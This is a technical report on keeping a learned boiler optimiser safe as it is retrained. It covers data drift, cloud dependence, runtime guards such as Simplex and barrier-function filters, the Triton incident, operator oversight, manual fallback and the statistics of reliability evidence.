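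Most of this research is about models that sort inputs into categories. The boiler's optimiser predicts quantities, and *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) notes that researchers have studied forgetting much less in models that do this. Replay is probably still the supplier's best precaution. The supplier could keep a library of data from cold starts, sudden load changes and other rare events, and include it in every retraining. Someone would have to choose the events and remove those that repairs have made obsolete.

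### Pooled data from many sites

Pooling partly solves the problem of narrow data. In 17 days, 100 identical boilers supplying 400 readings each would give the supplier the 40,000 it needs. The supplier could also use another customer's cold starts to train the model for a boiler that never stops in winter.

But boilers and their sensors are not identical, and a fault at one site can affect every other customer's model. Suppose a large customer supplies half of all the readings at low load, and its oxygen probe shows 2% when the flue gas contains 3%. The flame at every site burns cleanly with 3% oxygen, but half of the readings record clean combustion at 2%. A model that cannot tell the sites apart may settle on a target of 2.5%. The boilers with accurate probes then run with less air than they should, while the customer with the faulty probe runs at a true 3.5%, which wastes a little gas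 but is safer than before. Checking the probes only on the boilers that are short of air would not reveal the fault.

The supplier could avoid some of this by giving the model each site's identity or by fitting a separate correction for each boiler. It could also leave one site at a time out of training and test the model on that site. This would show whether the model works on a boiler it wasn't trained on, such as any new customer's.

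A model that works well at many sites may still do poorly at a new one. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) describes a model trained on 12 electricity grids to predict voltages and power flows. On a grid it had not seen, some of its predictions were worse than guessing the average. The researchers could adapt it to the new grid, but without safeguards this made its predictions for the original 12 much worse. On a measure of forgetting that is near zero when nothing is lost, it scored about 1,892% for active power, compared with about 1% when the researchers used replay and a penalty on parameter changes. A boiler supplier that adjusts its shared model for one new customer could make it worse for all the others in the same way.

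### Cloud training and cloud inference

When a model is only trained in the cloud, the finished model runs on a computer at the plant, and the network only has to carry readings out and new versions in. When the model runs in the cloud, the network becomes part of the control loop, because the boiler's readings travel to the data centre and each setpoint travels back.

| Event | Cloud training, model runs at the plant | Cloud inference |
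|---|---|---|
| Slow connection | The next version arrives later | Each setpoint arrives later |
| Lost connection | The present version keeps running | New setpoints stop |
| Supplier ends the service | The model can keep running but no longer improves | The optimiser stops working |
| Supplier changes the model | A new version has to reach the plant first | Behaviour can change with no installation at the plant |

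The boiler's optimiser sends one setpoint a minute, so a half-second delay would hardly matter. In a loop that corrects a motor ten times a second, the same delay would make every command five steps out of date. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet OT's timing requirements, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

A lost connection is more serious for the boiler. The burner might run cleanly with 10% extra air at high load but need 20% at low load. If the connection fails at high load and the factory's machines then stop drawing steam, the air controller keeps the last ratio it received, so the flame runs short of air. A model at the plant would adjust the ratio within a minute. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can work on site or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud.

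Suppliers also close services. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, ran Lookout for Equipment, which learned the normal behaviour of industrial equipment and raised an alarm when that behaviour changed. According to the end-of-support notice on AWS's *Amazon Lookout for Equipment* page, customers could no longer reach the service's console or resources after 7 October 2026. AWS's *Preserve access and explore alternatives for Amazon Lookout for Equipment* shows that it closed the service to new customers a year earlier and offered scripts for moving models to another of its products. A year is reasonable notice for a monitoring tool, but a plant would have to test the replacement as it would any new model.

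The closure can also affect customers who never dealt with the cloud company. Control Solutions' *Notice Regarding Amazon Web Services* tells buyers of its connected devices that Amazon has discontinued some of the services described in the user guides. A boiler can last for decades, so its owner should expect it to outlast several such services and perhaps the optimiser's supplier.

Finally, retraining in the cloud takes commercially sensitive plant data out of the operator's control. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that measurements that would otherwise be short-lived can persist in a model trained on them. Deleting the readings from the supplier's storage would not remove their influence on the model's parameters. The agencies also note that a foreign supplier may have to obey orders from its own government that conflict with the customer's interests. They suggest a data usage policy that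 covers where the data are kept, how they are transferred and whether the supplier may train on them.

### Frequent retraining or a frozen model

The main argument for retraining is that a frozen model can become badly wrong. In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on January data from a 660-megawatt power plant to predict the drop in flue-gas pressure across an air preheater. This drop increases as the preheater clogs. Between 7 and 10 April, the model's daily error exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row, which was the researchers' trigger for retraining. A change in how often the plant's data were sampled may have contributed to the error.

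The researchers retrained the model in three ways, using batches of either five or eight days of data. These are the errors on the rest of April:

| Parameters updated | 5-day batches | 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the network only | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| All layers | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Several models combined (ensemble) | 0.056 | 0.065 |

The original test error was about 0.038, so the best method for each batch size restored nearly all of the model's accuracy. The worst method's error was about 70% higher than the best's, and the best method differed between the two batch sizes. Ashraf and colleagues recommend the ensemble for five-day batches, but updating the last layer did better in their own results. They did not report how the updated models performed on January's data, so the experiment doesn't show what the models forgot.

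A much larger comparison also favours retraining, though not with process data. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 tests on artificial data, network intrusions and loan defaults, changing the relationship between inputs and answers partway through. The average accuracy after the change was:

| Data | Frozen model | Retraining on a schedule | Updating after every example |
|---|---|---|---|
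| Artificial | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network intrusions | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Scheduled retraining was also more accurate than two kinds of triggered retraining when the change was gradual, as burner wear is. On the artificial data, it was 9.8 percentage points more accurate than retraining triggered by the error rate, which used up most of its permitted retrainings on random noise before the change began. It was 16 points more accurate than retraining triggered by a statistical change detector, which seldom picked up gradual change. Triggered retraining did slightly better when conditions kept switching back and forth, but that difference could have been due to chance.

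Updating after every example did best in all three cases, but this result is hard to apply to a boiler. Dasari's models were simple and linear, and they received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. The boiler has no carbon monoxide sensor, so its optimiser never receives the measurement that matters most for safety. If the nozzle wears and the flame starts to produce carbon monoxide, retraining every hour on oxygen and gas readings would not necessarily correct the problem. The ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI also rules out continual learning for any model that can affect a safety function.

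Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, argue against continuous updating because it can cause forgetting and change a controller that is working well. They propose to record several measures of performance, such as cost and safety margins, during a period of good operation. A monitor then calculates how far the present values are from that period:

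T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of present values, μ is their average in the good period, and Σ describes how the values normally vary together. The controller changes only if T² exceeds a limit. It first adjusts its existing parameters, and engineers fit a new process model only if that fails, because collecting the data may mean disturbing the plant or even disconnecting it. The researchers tested the scheme on a simulated district heating system. The scheme depends on choosing the right measures, which for the boiler would have to include carbon monoxide.

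The case for a frozen model is that its test results stay valid for as long as the boiler stays the same, and operators can learn its habits. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the choice as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. For the boiler, suppose a fresh version saves 2% of the gas compared with a conventional controller, and that drift reduces this by 0.2 percentage points each month:

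| Retraining | Average saving | New versions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.9% | 12 |
| Every three months | 1.7% | 4 |
| Yearly | 0.8% | 1 |

Retraining every three months achieves about 90% of the saving from monthly retraining, with a third as many chances to introduce a new error. The model would perform worse than the conventional controller if it went more than ten months without retraining.

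A conventional controller would follow a curve, set by an engineer, of the oxygen the burner needs at each load. It too needs retuning as the burner wears, but a technician can retune it at the annual service with a portable analyser that measures carbon monoxide directly. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before choosing AI. Simple models can also be good at control. Raisch and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a neural network predicted building temperatures best but a linear model controlled the heating better.

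For this boiler, the conventional curve is the better choice if the optimiser's saving is small. If the saving is worthwhile, the supplier should retrain the model only a few times a year and after major repairs. Frequent retraining makes more sense where raw materials change every week and a laboratory tests the product every day, because the tests quickly provide correct answers for each new version to learn from.

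## Limits, independent protection and fallback

A factory that cannot check every new version of its optimiser can still limit what any version is able to do. This supports a broader claim: a plant need not treat a model as safety-critical if something simpler stands between the model and harm. The argument has four premises:

1. The guard is independent, so that whatever makes the model fail does not also disable the guard.
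2. It covers every hazard that the model's output could create.
3. It acts in time.
4. The model does not call on it too often.

If all four hold, a bad output leads to harm only when the guard also happens to fail. The ISO/IEC usage levels give credit for separation for the same reason. But the guard is now the safety-critical component, so someone still has to specify, test and maintain it. Relying on the guard instead of the model is usually worthwhile, since a guard can be small and never needs retraining.

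### Fixed limits on the output

A runtime guard is a simple, separately verified component that checks or corrects a model's output before it reaches the process. The simplest kind is a fixed limit. For example, a controller beside the boiler could accept any setpoint between 10% and 30% extra air and replace anything outside that range with the nearest permitted value. A technician can test this by entering values on both sides of each limit, and the limits work the same way for every version of the optimiser.

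A limit that blocks unsafe actions is much stronger than a penalty during training, which only makes such actions less likely. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, simulated a learned system that defends a factory's network. Training penalised unsafe actions, but a separate check also examined every action before the system could carry it out and blocked unsafe ones regardless of what the model had learned.

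Choosing the limits is harder, because the burner may need only 10% extra air at high load but 20% at low load. A lower limit of 10% lets the optimiser give the flame too little air at low load. A lower limit of 20% is safe at both loads, but at high load it adds about 1.7 percentage points of oxygen to the flue gas. If each point raises gas use by 0.5%, the factory burns about 0.9% more gas at high load, which cancels nearly half of the 2% saving expected from the optimiser.

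A limit that follows the load avoids most of this loss and still needs only a short table of numbers. But the guard then needs a correct reading of the load, and the table needs retuning as the burner wears. A limit on the setpoint also does not guarantee the actual air flow. If the fan's damper slips, the controller can receive a setpoint of 20% and deliver 8%.

### The Simplex arrangement

A fixed limit checks one output at a time, so it can miss a series of permitted outputs that together cause trouble. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, monitors the state of the plant and takes control away from the model when necessary. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: an unverified advanced controller, a trusted simple controller, and a monitor that switches between them.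 Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and update controllers on running systems, which is close to the boiler supplier's problem.

The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). On the boiler, it could follow the engineer's fixed curve of oxygen against load, though the boiler would then burn a little more gas than under the advanced controller.

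The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose that a later version of the optimiser also controls the firing rate, and that the steam pressure must stay below 10 bar. The optimiser can raise the pressure by at most 1 bar a minute, the simple controller needs one minute to stop a rise, and the monitor checks every 30 seconds. The pressure could therefore rise for another 1.5 minutes after passing the switching point, which must be no higher than

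10 − 1 × (1 + 0.5) = 8.5 bar

If engineers can only prove that the simple controller stops a rise within two minutes, the switching point drops to 7.5 bar. The optimiser then loses one bar of its operating range, even if the controller needs only one minute in practice. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that chooses among several simple controllers and calculates, while the system runs, the states from which each can recover. In tests on path tracking for mobile robots, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than 10% of the time between commands.

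Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a rotary pendulum and a small rover. They could calculate the recoverable states for the pendulum, but for the rover they set limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles, because it is hard to write equations for every unsafe situation a vehicle might meet. A worn burner is probably more like the rover in this respect.

They also warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. If the monitor returned control to the optimiser as soon as the pressure fell below 8.5 bar, the boiler might switch controllers every 30 seconds. Waiting until the pressure falls below 8 bar would prevent most of this switching. Both controllers ran on one chip, in two isolated virtual machines. The isolation contains a software crash or an intrusion on the model's side, but a failure of the chip or its power supply would stop both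 controllers. A boiler with this design would still need its separate burner protection system.

### Filters based on control barrier functions

A barrier-function filter leaves the advanced controller in charge and changes its command as little as possible. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states with a function h, which is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter allows only commands for which

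dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The system may approach the limit quickly when it is far away and h is large, but it may not get any closer once it reaches the limit, where h is zero. Ames and colleagues show that if a permitted command exists in every state, a controller that always uses permitted commands, and varies them smoothly enough, keeps the system from leaving the safe set.

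For the boiler, let p be the pressure in bar, and let the command u set its rate of rise in bar per minute. The limit is 10 bar, so h = 10 − p. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5 × (10 − p)

At 9 bar, the highest permitted command is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the optimiser outputs 2, the filter reduces it to 0.5. The pressure then rises to 9.63 bar after two minutes and 9.92 bar after five, but never reaches 10 bar, which it would reach in 30 seconds without the filter.

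This guarantee assumes that only the command changes the pressure. Suppose some of the factory's machines stop drawing steam, which adds a rise of 0.8 bar a minute that the filter's model doesn't include:

dp/dt = u + 0.8

At 10 bar, the filter allows no further rise from the command, but the pressure is still climbing by 0.8 bar a minute. What happens next depends on whether the command can lower the pressure. The table assumes that the optimiser always asks for more than the filter allows:

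| Situation | Command at 9 bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, request of 2 | 2 | Reaches 10 bar in 30 seconds |
| Filter, no other influence | 0.5 | Approaches 10 bar but never reaches it |
| Filter, unmodelled rise, command can lower pressure | 0.5 | Passes 10 bar after 58 seconds and approaches 11.6 bar |
| Filter, unmodelled rise, command cannot lower pressure | 0.5 | Passes 10 bar after 58 seconds and keeps rising by 0.8 bar a minute |

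The figure of 11.6 follows from a result in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018). For a filter like this one, the disturbance shifts the effective limit by the size of the disturbance divided by the filter's gain, here 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 bar. Kolathaya and Ames also mention earlier experiments in which small sensing errors led to breached lane limits and delays led to collisions between flying vehicles.

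An engineer who knows that such disturbances never exceed 0.8 can subtract that amount in advance:

u ≤ 0.5 × (10 − p) − 0.8

At 9 bar, the filter then requires a command of −0.3 or lower, and the pressure stays below 10 bar. However, in calm conditions the boiler can no longer hold more than 8.4 bar. This solution also fails if the burner's lowest firing rate makes more steam than the factory uses, because only closing the fuel valves will lower the pressure.

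A higher gain reduces the effect of the disturbance but makes slow updates riskier. With a gain of 2, the same disturbance moves the limit by only 0.4 bar. However, at 9 bar the filter would permit the full request of 2 bar per minute, and if it updated only once a minute, the pressure could reach 11 bar before the next update. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) generally excludes such sampling effects and measurement noise from its guarantee.

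Several other assumptions can fail on a real plant:

- **The reading may be wrong.** As Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out, a standard filter needs exact knowledge of the system's state. A pressure sensor that reads 0.5 bar low raises the boiler's real limit to 10.5 bar.
- **There may be no permitted command.** At 10.4 bar, the original filter requires the pressure to fall by 0.2 bar a minute. If the burner can lower it by only 0.1, the safety condition and the equipment's limits conflict, a problem that Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study in detail. The designers must decide in advance what happens then, and on a boiler the answer should be to shut off the fuel.
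- **The command may act too indirectly.** A gas valve first changes the heat in the furnace, and the pressure follows. The simple condition cannot restrain a command that has no immediate effect on dh/dt, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. Engineers need a more complicated version that looks further ahead.
- **The filter may disturb the control loop.** In an aircraft example, *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) found that a filter kept the pitch rate within bounds but brought the loop to the edge of instability while it was active.

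*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems that is guaranteed to keep them within their limits as long as disturbances stay within a known bound. A faster version uses a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. A plant that installed the faster version would therefore be relying on a second learned model to keep the first within its limits.

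### Coverage and the number of interventions

The pressure filter acts in time if its assumptions hold, but it does nothing about the flame. Minimum and maximum air flow limits would protect against many of the outputs that could blow out the flame or produce carbon monoxide. Neither guard would detect a blocked flue. A guard covers only the hazards that somebody listed, so it will probably miss any hazard that the plant's analysis missed.

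The claim fails for the boiler as installed because the burner protection system has no carbon monoxide trip. The system does shut the burner down on flame failure, but calling the optimiser "protected by a SIL 2 system" would misleadingly imply that it also protects against carbon monoxide.

An optimiser also tends to operate at its limits. If less air always lowers the calculated cost, it will select the lowest permitted air flow for much of the day. That limit then becomes the boiler's normal setpoint, and an error in it does harm continuously. The guard enforcing the limit works in continuous mode rather than responding to rare demands, so its own failure is enough to create a hazard.

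The factory can reduce this problem by giving the optimiser a working limit of 12% extra air and setting the guard at 10%. The guard should then act only when something has gone wrong, which makes its log useful for comparing versions. If it acted twice a month under version 7 and twice a day under version 8, the staff would know within a week that the new version was worse, whereas a rise in flame-outs could take years to show.

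### How independence is lost

Many plants lose independent protection by sharing components to make small savings. The low-oxygen trip described earlier shared a probe with the optimiser, so one air leak gave both a false reading. Shared software can cause the same problem. If a supplier delivers the guard and the optimiser in one package, and both use the same code to convert the probe's current into an oxygen reading, an error in that code makes both fail together.

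A second copy of the guard would not help, because it would contain the same error. *GURU* reports that in nuclear power, the main concern about shared failures in digital control is software faults that identical copies have in common, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues for combining different algorithms or types of sensor.

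The guard and the optimiser may also share a network. If they communicate through one switch, its failure can cut off both, so the guard should hold or restore a safe setting when messages stop. The supplier's update link gives attackers another way in. SANS, a security training organisation, reported in its *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) that unauthorised external access accounted for half of all reported incidents in industrial control systems.

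In 2017, attackers installed malware, later known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. E&E News, which identified the site as Petro Rabigh in a 2019 investigation, reported that the attackers had entered the company's office computers through a badly configured firewall. From there they moved to the plant's networks and then to the safety controllers.

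The safety system had already shut down part of the plant in June. The manufacturer's specialists tested a controller, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped again, while the control room's screens looked normal. Investigators then found the malware in at least six controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

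The attackers probably did not intend the August shutdown. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically went to a safe state. The malware could have given the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

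Triton, which did not involve a learned model, shows how the arithmetic of protection layers can fail. The factory's estimate of 0.0005 explosions a year came from multiplying the rate of flame-outs by the chance that the shutdown fails. An intruder who controls both the air-fuel ratio and the protection system can cause a flame-out and block the shutdown at the same time. If such an intrusion succeeded once in 100 years and caused an explosion, the rate would be at least 0.01 a year, 20 times the estimate. Integrity levels for random faults don't protect against such an attack.

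The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect the safety systems' engineering computers to any other network. Where another application needs data from the safety system, a one-way gateway can send readings out while blocking incoming commands. The agency also recommends strict control of the physical keys that allow staff to reprogram safety controllers. The boiler's supplier could therefore receive a record of every burner trip to improve its optimiser, but the supplier's update link should have no route to the burner protection system.

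After the June shutdown, the specialists looked for a faulty device, and the matter appeared settled once the device passed its tests. Where a learned model is in use, an engineer investigating an unexplained burner trip should also check which model version was running and who had connected to the site.

### Human approval

Some plants may prefer to use a person as the safeguard. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. They also warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

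Approving every output is seldom practical. The boiler's optimiser produces 1,440 setpoints a day. If the operator spent 10 seconds on each, approval would take four hours a day, and 10 seconds is too short to judge whether a burner will run cleanly. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. For example, the operator could approve a range of air-fuel ratios for the shift and review only changes outside it.

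Because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, approval also protects the plant less than it seems to. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to report, even though the other instruments showed the correct information. Students without the aid noticed 97%. Many students with the aid also followed it when it was wrong and the instruments contradicted it.

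The participants were not trained operators, but related experiments found the same kinds of errors among professional pilots. A plant should therefore not assume that experienced operators will catch the optimiser's mistakes as often as they caught the old controller's. It helps if operators form a judgement before seeing the recommendation, or have a reading that the model doesn't use, such as a carbon monoxide measurement.

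### Manual operation and loss of skill

The fallback is the conventional controller or manual operation that takes over when the model is switched off. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a mechanism for returning to traditional automation or manual control, with predefined thresholds for using it. They also want the operator, not the supplier, to control when AI features are on.

A working switch is of little use if nobody can run the process afterwards. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills needed during a failure. Evidence from other fields gives this warning mixed support. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the automation. Similarly, a boiler operator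 may remember how to move the air damper but forget how much air the burner needs at low load.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that skills can fade within months.

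Few plants seem confident that they could operate manually for long. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports the results of the SANS survey of 696 industrial security practitioners published in November 2026. Respondents rated whether critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central SCADA or DCS control, for more than 48 hours:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
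|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

The 40% who did not know may be the most worrying group, because a plant can find out by trying. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that only 29% of organisations tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. In 2023, SANS found that 56% had documented and exercised a plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. The two figures don't show a decline, because the SANS question was much easier to answer yes to.

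In a separate survey of senior security executives, everyone who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised. Hinton notes that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS did not disclose how many executives responded. Seven security vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools, sponsored the practitioner survey. The contrast between the surveys is still suggestive, because frontline staff and plant managers had to attend only 58% of the incident drills that executives described, while office IT security staff had to attend 83%.

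Losing an optimiser is much less serious than losing a whole control system. When the factory switches its optimiser off, the pressure and air controllers keep working and need only a fixed ratio. The 15% figure therefore underestimates how many plants could manage without a learned model. It is more relevant where the model replaced the conventional controller, or where both run on the same computers.

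The fallback can also depend on one or two people. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key staff would delay their response or put it at severe risk. The factory can test for this dependence by running the boiler without the optimiser for one shift every month, including a cold start, with a different operator each time. This uses a little more gas and keeps the fixed air curve up to date.

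### Learned controllers in operation

In one of the best-known early cases, Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from models built by its AI laboratory DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling at one data centre by up to 40%. In 2018, it let a model control data-centre cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were uncertain and chose the most efficient of those that met the operators' safety constraints. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits, and operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. Energy savings began at about 12% and rose to about 30% within months.

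This design combines a fixed limit, a separate local check and a tested fallback. Google also kept the model within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. The model was easier to safeguard than a burner optimiser because a cooling failure normally develops more slowly than a flame failure and mostly threatens equipment.

In a later trial, published in 2022 by Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, reinforcement learning controlled the cooling in two commercial buildings and cut energy use by about 9% and 13% compared with the existing controls. The gap between these results and Google's 30% shows how much savings depend on how well the old system was tuned.

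In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days. The controller moved the valves directly, keeping product quality and liquid levels in range while making use of waste heat. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not managed this. The engineers trained the controller in a simulator and compared its choices with past operation before connecting it to the plant. The plant adopted it permanently after about a year of use. Yokogawa reported about 40% less steam use than under manual control, so a plant that already has a good automatic controller should expect a smaller gain.

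In 2025, Yokogawa reported a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers work together to remove acid gases. It cut the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, by 10% to 15%, and electricity use by about 5%. The 2026 cement-kiln optimiser described earlier had impressive results on operating records, but results on records are weaker evidence than months of live control.

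These installations show that learned controllers can run real processes for long periods behind conventional limits. The main published figures cover energy and materials, and most come from companies that built or sell the systems. They don't include how often a limit stopped a command, how often operators took over, or how the plant behaved when they did. That information would help a buyer judge whether the limits or the model are keeping the plant safe, and would be more useful for that purpose than further evidence of savings.

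## Evidence that a changed model is still safe

Limits and protection reduce what a bad model version can do, but the plant still needs evidence that they are enough for the version it is running. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For example, the plant can test the claim that, with version 7 of the optimiser in control, this boiler loses its flame through too much air no more than 0.2 times a year, which is the most that the factory's explosion target allows. A general claim that the optimiser "is safe" is too vague to test.

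Engineers use a safety case to argue that a changed model is still safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building this argument for learned components. Its six stages cover, in order, the model's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

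A safety case is also a convenient place to record which evidence depends on the model version:

| Evidence for the boiler | Does it survive a new version of the optimiser? |
|---|---|
| Tests of the burner protection system | Yes, but the demand rate in the risk calculation may change |
| Tests of the fixed limits on the optimiser's output | Yes, if the limits and their software stay the same |
| Hazard analysis | Mostly, unless the new version has new inputs or controls something new |
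| Scenario tests and formal proofs | No, but the supplier can often repeat them within days |
| Hours of operation without a failure | Only in part, and only with an argument that the new version is no worse |

Operating hours are the hardest of these to replace, because nobody can repeat a year of operation in a day.

### How much failure-free operation can show

Suppose that a model fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). The 95% confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

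e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

To show a rate of at most one failure per million hours, a plant therefore needs about 3 million hours without a failure, or some 340 years on one boiler. If the supplier replaces the model every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. Even without a failure, that is only enough to show a rate of at most about 4 failures per thousand hours.

| Time between versions | Hours on one boiler | Bound from one boiler, per hour | Bound from 300 boilers, if their hours are independent |
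|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 730 | 0.0041 | 0.000014 |
| Three months | 2,190 | 0.0014 | 0.0000046 |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.00034 | 0.0000011 |

Without a carbon monoxide trip, the optimiser could be allowed to starve the flame of air no more than about twice per million hours. The only bound in the table low enough to show that a version meets this limit comes from running that version on 300 boilers for a year, and the supplier would replace it on the day the year ended.

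For a function that acts only on demand, such as the flame detector discussed earlier, the exact figures are 299 demands without a failure for a probability of failure per demand below 0.01, and 2,995 for one below 0.001.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the bound.

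*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, is one of two 1993 papers usually cited for this limit. It considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Butler and Finelli class anything worse than one failure per thousand hours as "low reliability", and a model version that is replaced every month on a single boiler cannot run for enough hours to show that it is better than that.

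Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an assessor's prior belief and update it with evidence. For an assessor who starts with no useful belief about the failure rate, the chance that a system with T failure-free hours survives another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After a month without failures, the optimiser has a 50% chance of running without failure for the next month, but only an 8% chance of doing so for the next year. To be much more confident than this, an assessor needs good reasons for confidence that predate the month's results.

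The same arithmetic applies outside process plants. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses it, with a safety factor of two, to calculate that a self-driving car would need about 844 million failure-free miles to show that it meets a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

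### What the bound takes for granted

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but the boiler's failure rate depends on the weather, the steam load and the wear of the burner. A version that ran from June to August has 2,200 failure-free hours, none of them in frost. Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate makes the problem harder because testers must estimate it separately for each period.

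To count operating hours as free of a particular failure, a plant must also have a way to detect that failure. The boiler as installed has no carbon monoxide sensor, so its records could show 730 hours without a failure even if the burner had produced the gas every morning.

Another assumption is that one result says nothing about the next. Salako and Zhao study what happens if failures come in clusters, using a model in which a failure can make the next one more likely. Take a flame detector that fails on 1% of demands, and suppose that 90% of its failures are followed by another. Its chance of passing 299 tests in a row is

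0.99 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.99)²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.73

A detector exactly as bad as the test is meant to exclude would pass nearly 75% of the time, compared with 5% if its failures were independent. Learned models tend to fail in clusters, so the last column of the table is too optimistic if all 300 boilers meet the same cold spell.

### Carrying evidence over from the old version

Plants and suppliers would like to count the old version's operating hours as evidence that the new one is safe. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, IEC 61508 accepts experience from past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. A model that changes every month would have to start counting again each time. Salako and colleagues see why some people find this too strict, since small changes to a system rarely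 make it much less reliable. This is less reassuring for retrained models, which can make many new errors even as their average accuracy improves.

The opposite policy, counting all the hours from before the change, is worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can harm reliability. Only a long run without failures after the fix can show that it worked.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what an assessor can claim between these extremes. Suppose that the old system's probability of failure on demand is known to be p, and that the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. If the new system is worse, it could in principle fail every time, so its expected probability of failure could be as high as

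1 − c × (1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.10, a hundred times the old figure, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 10% doubt.

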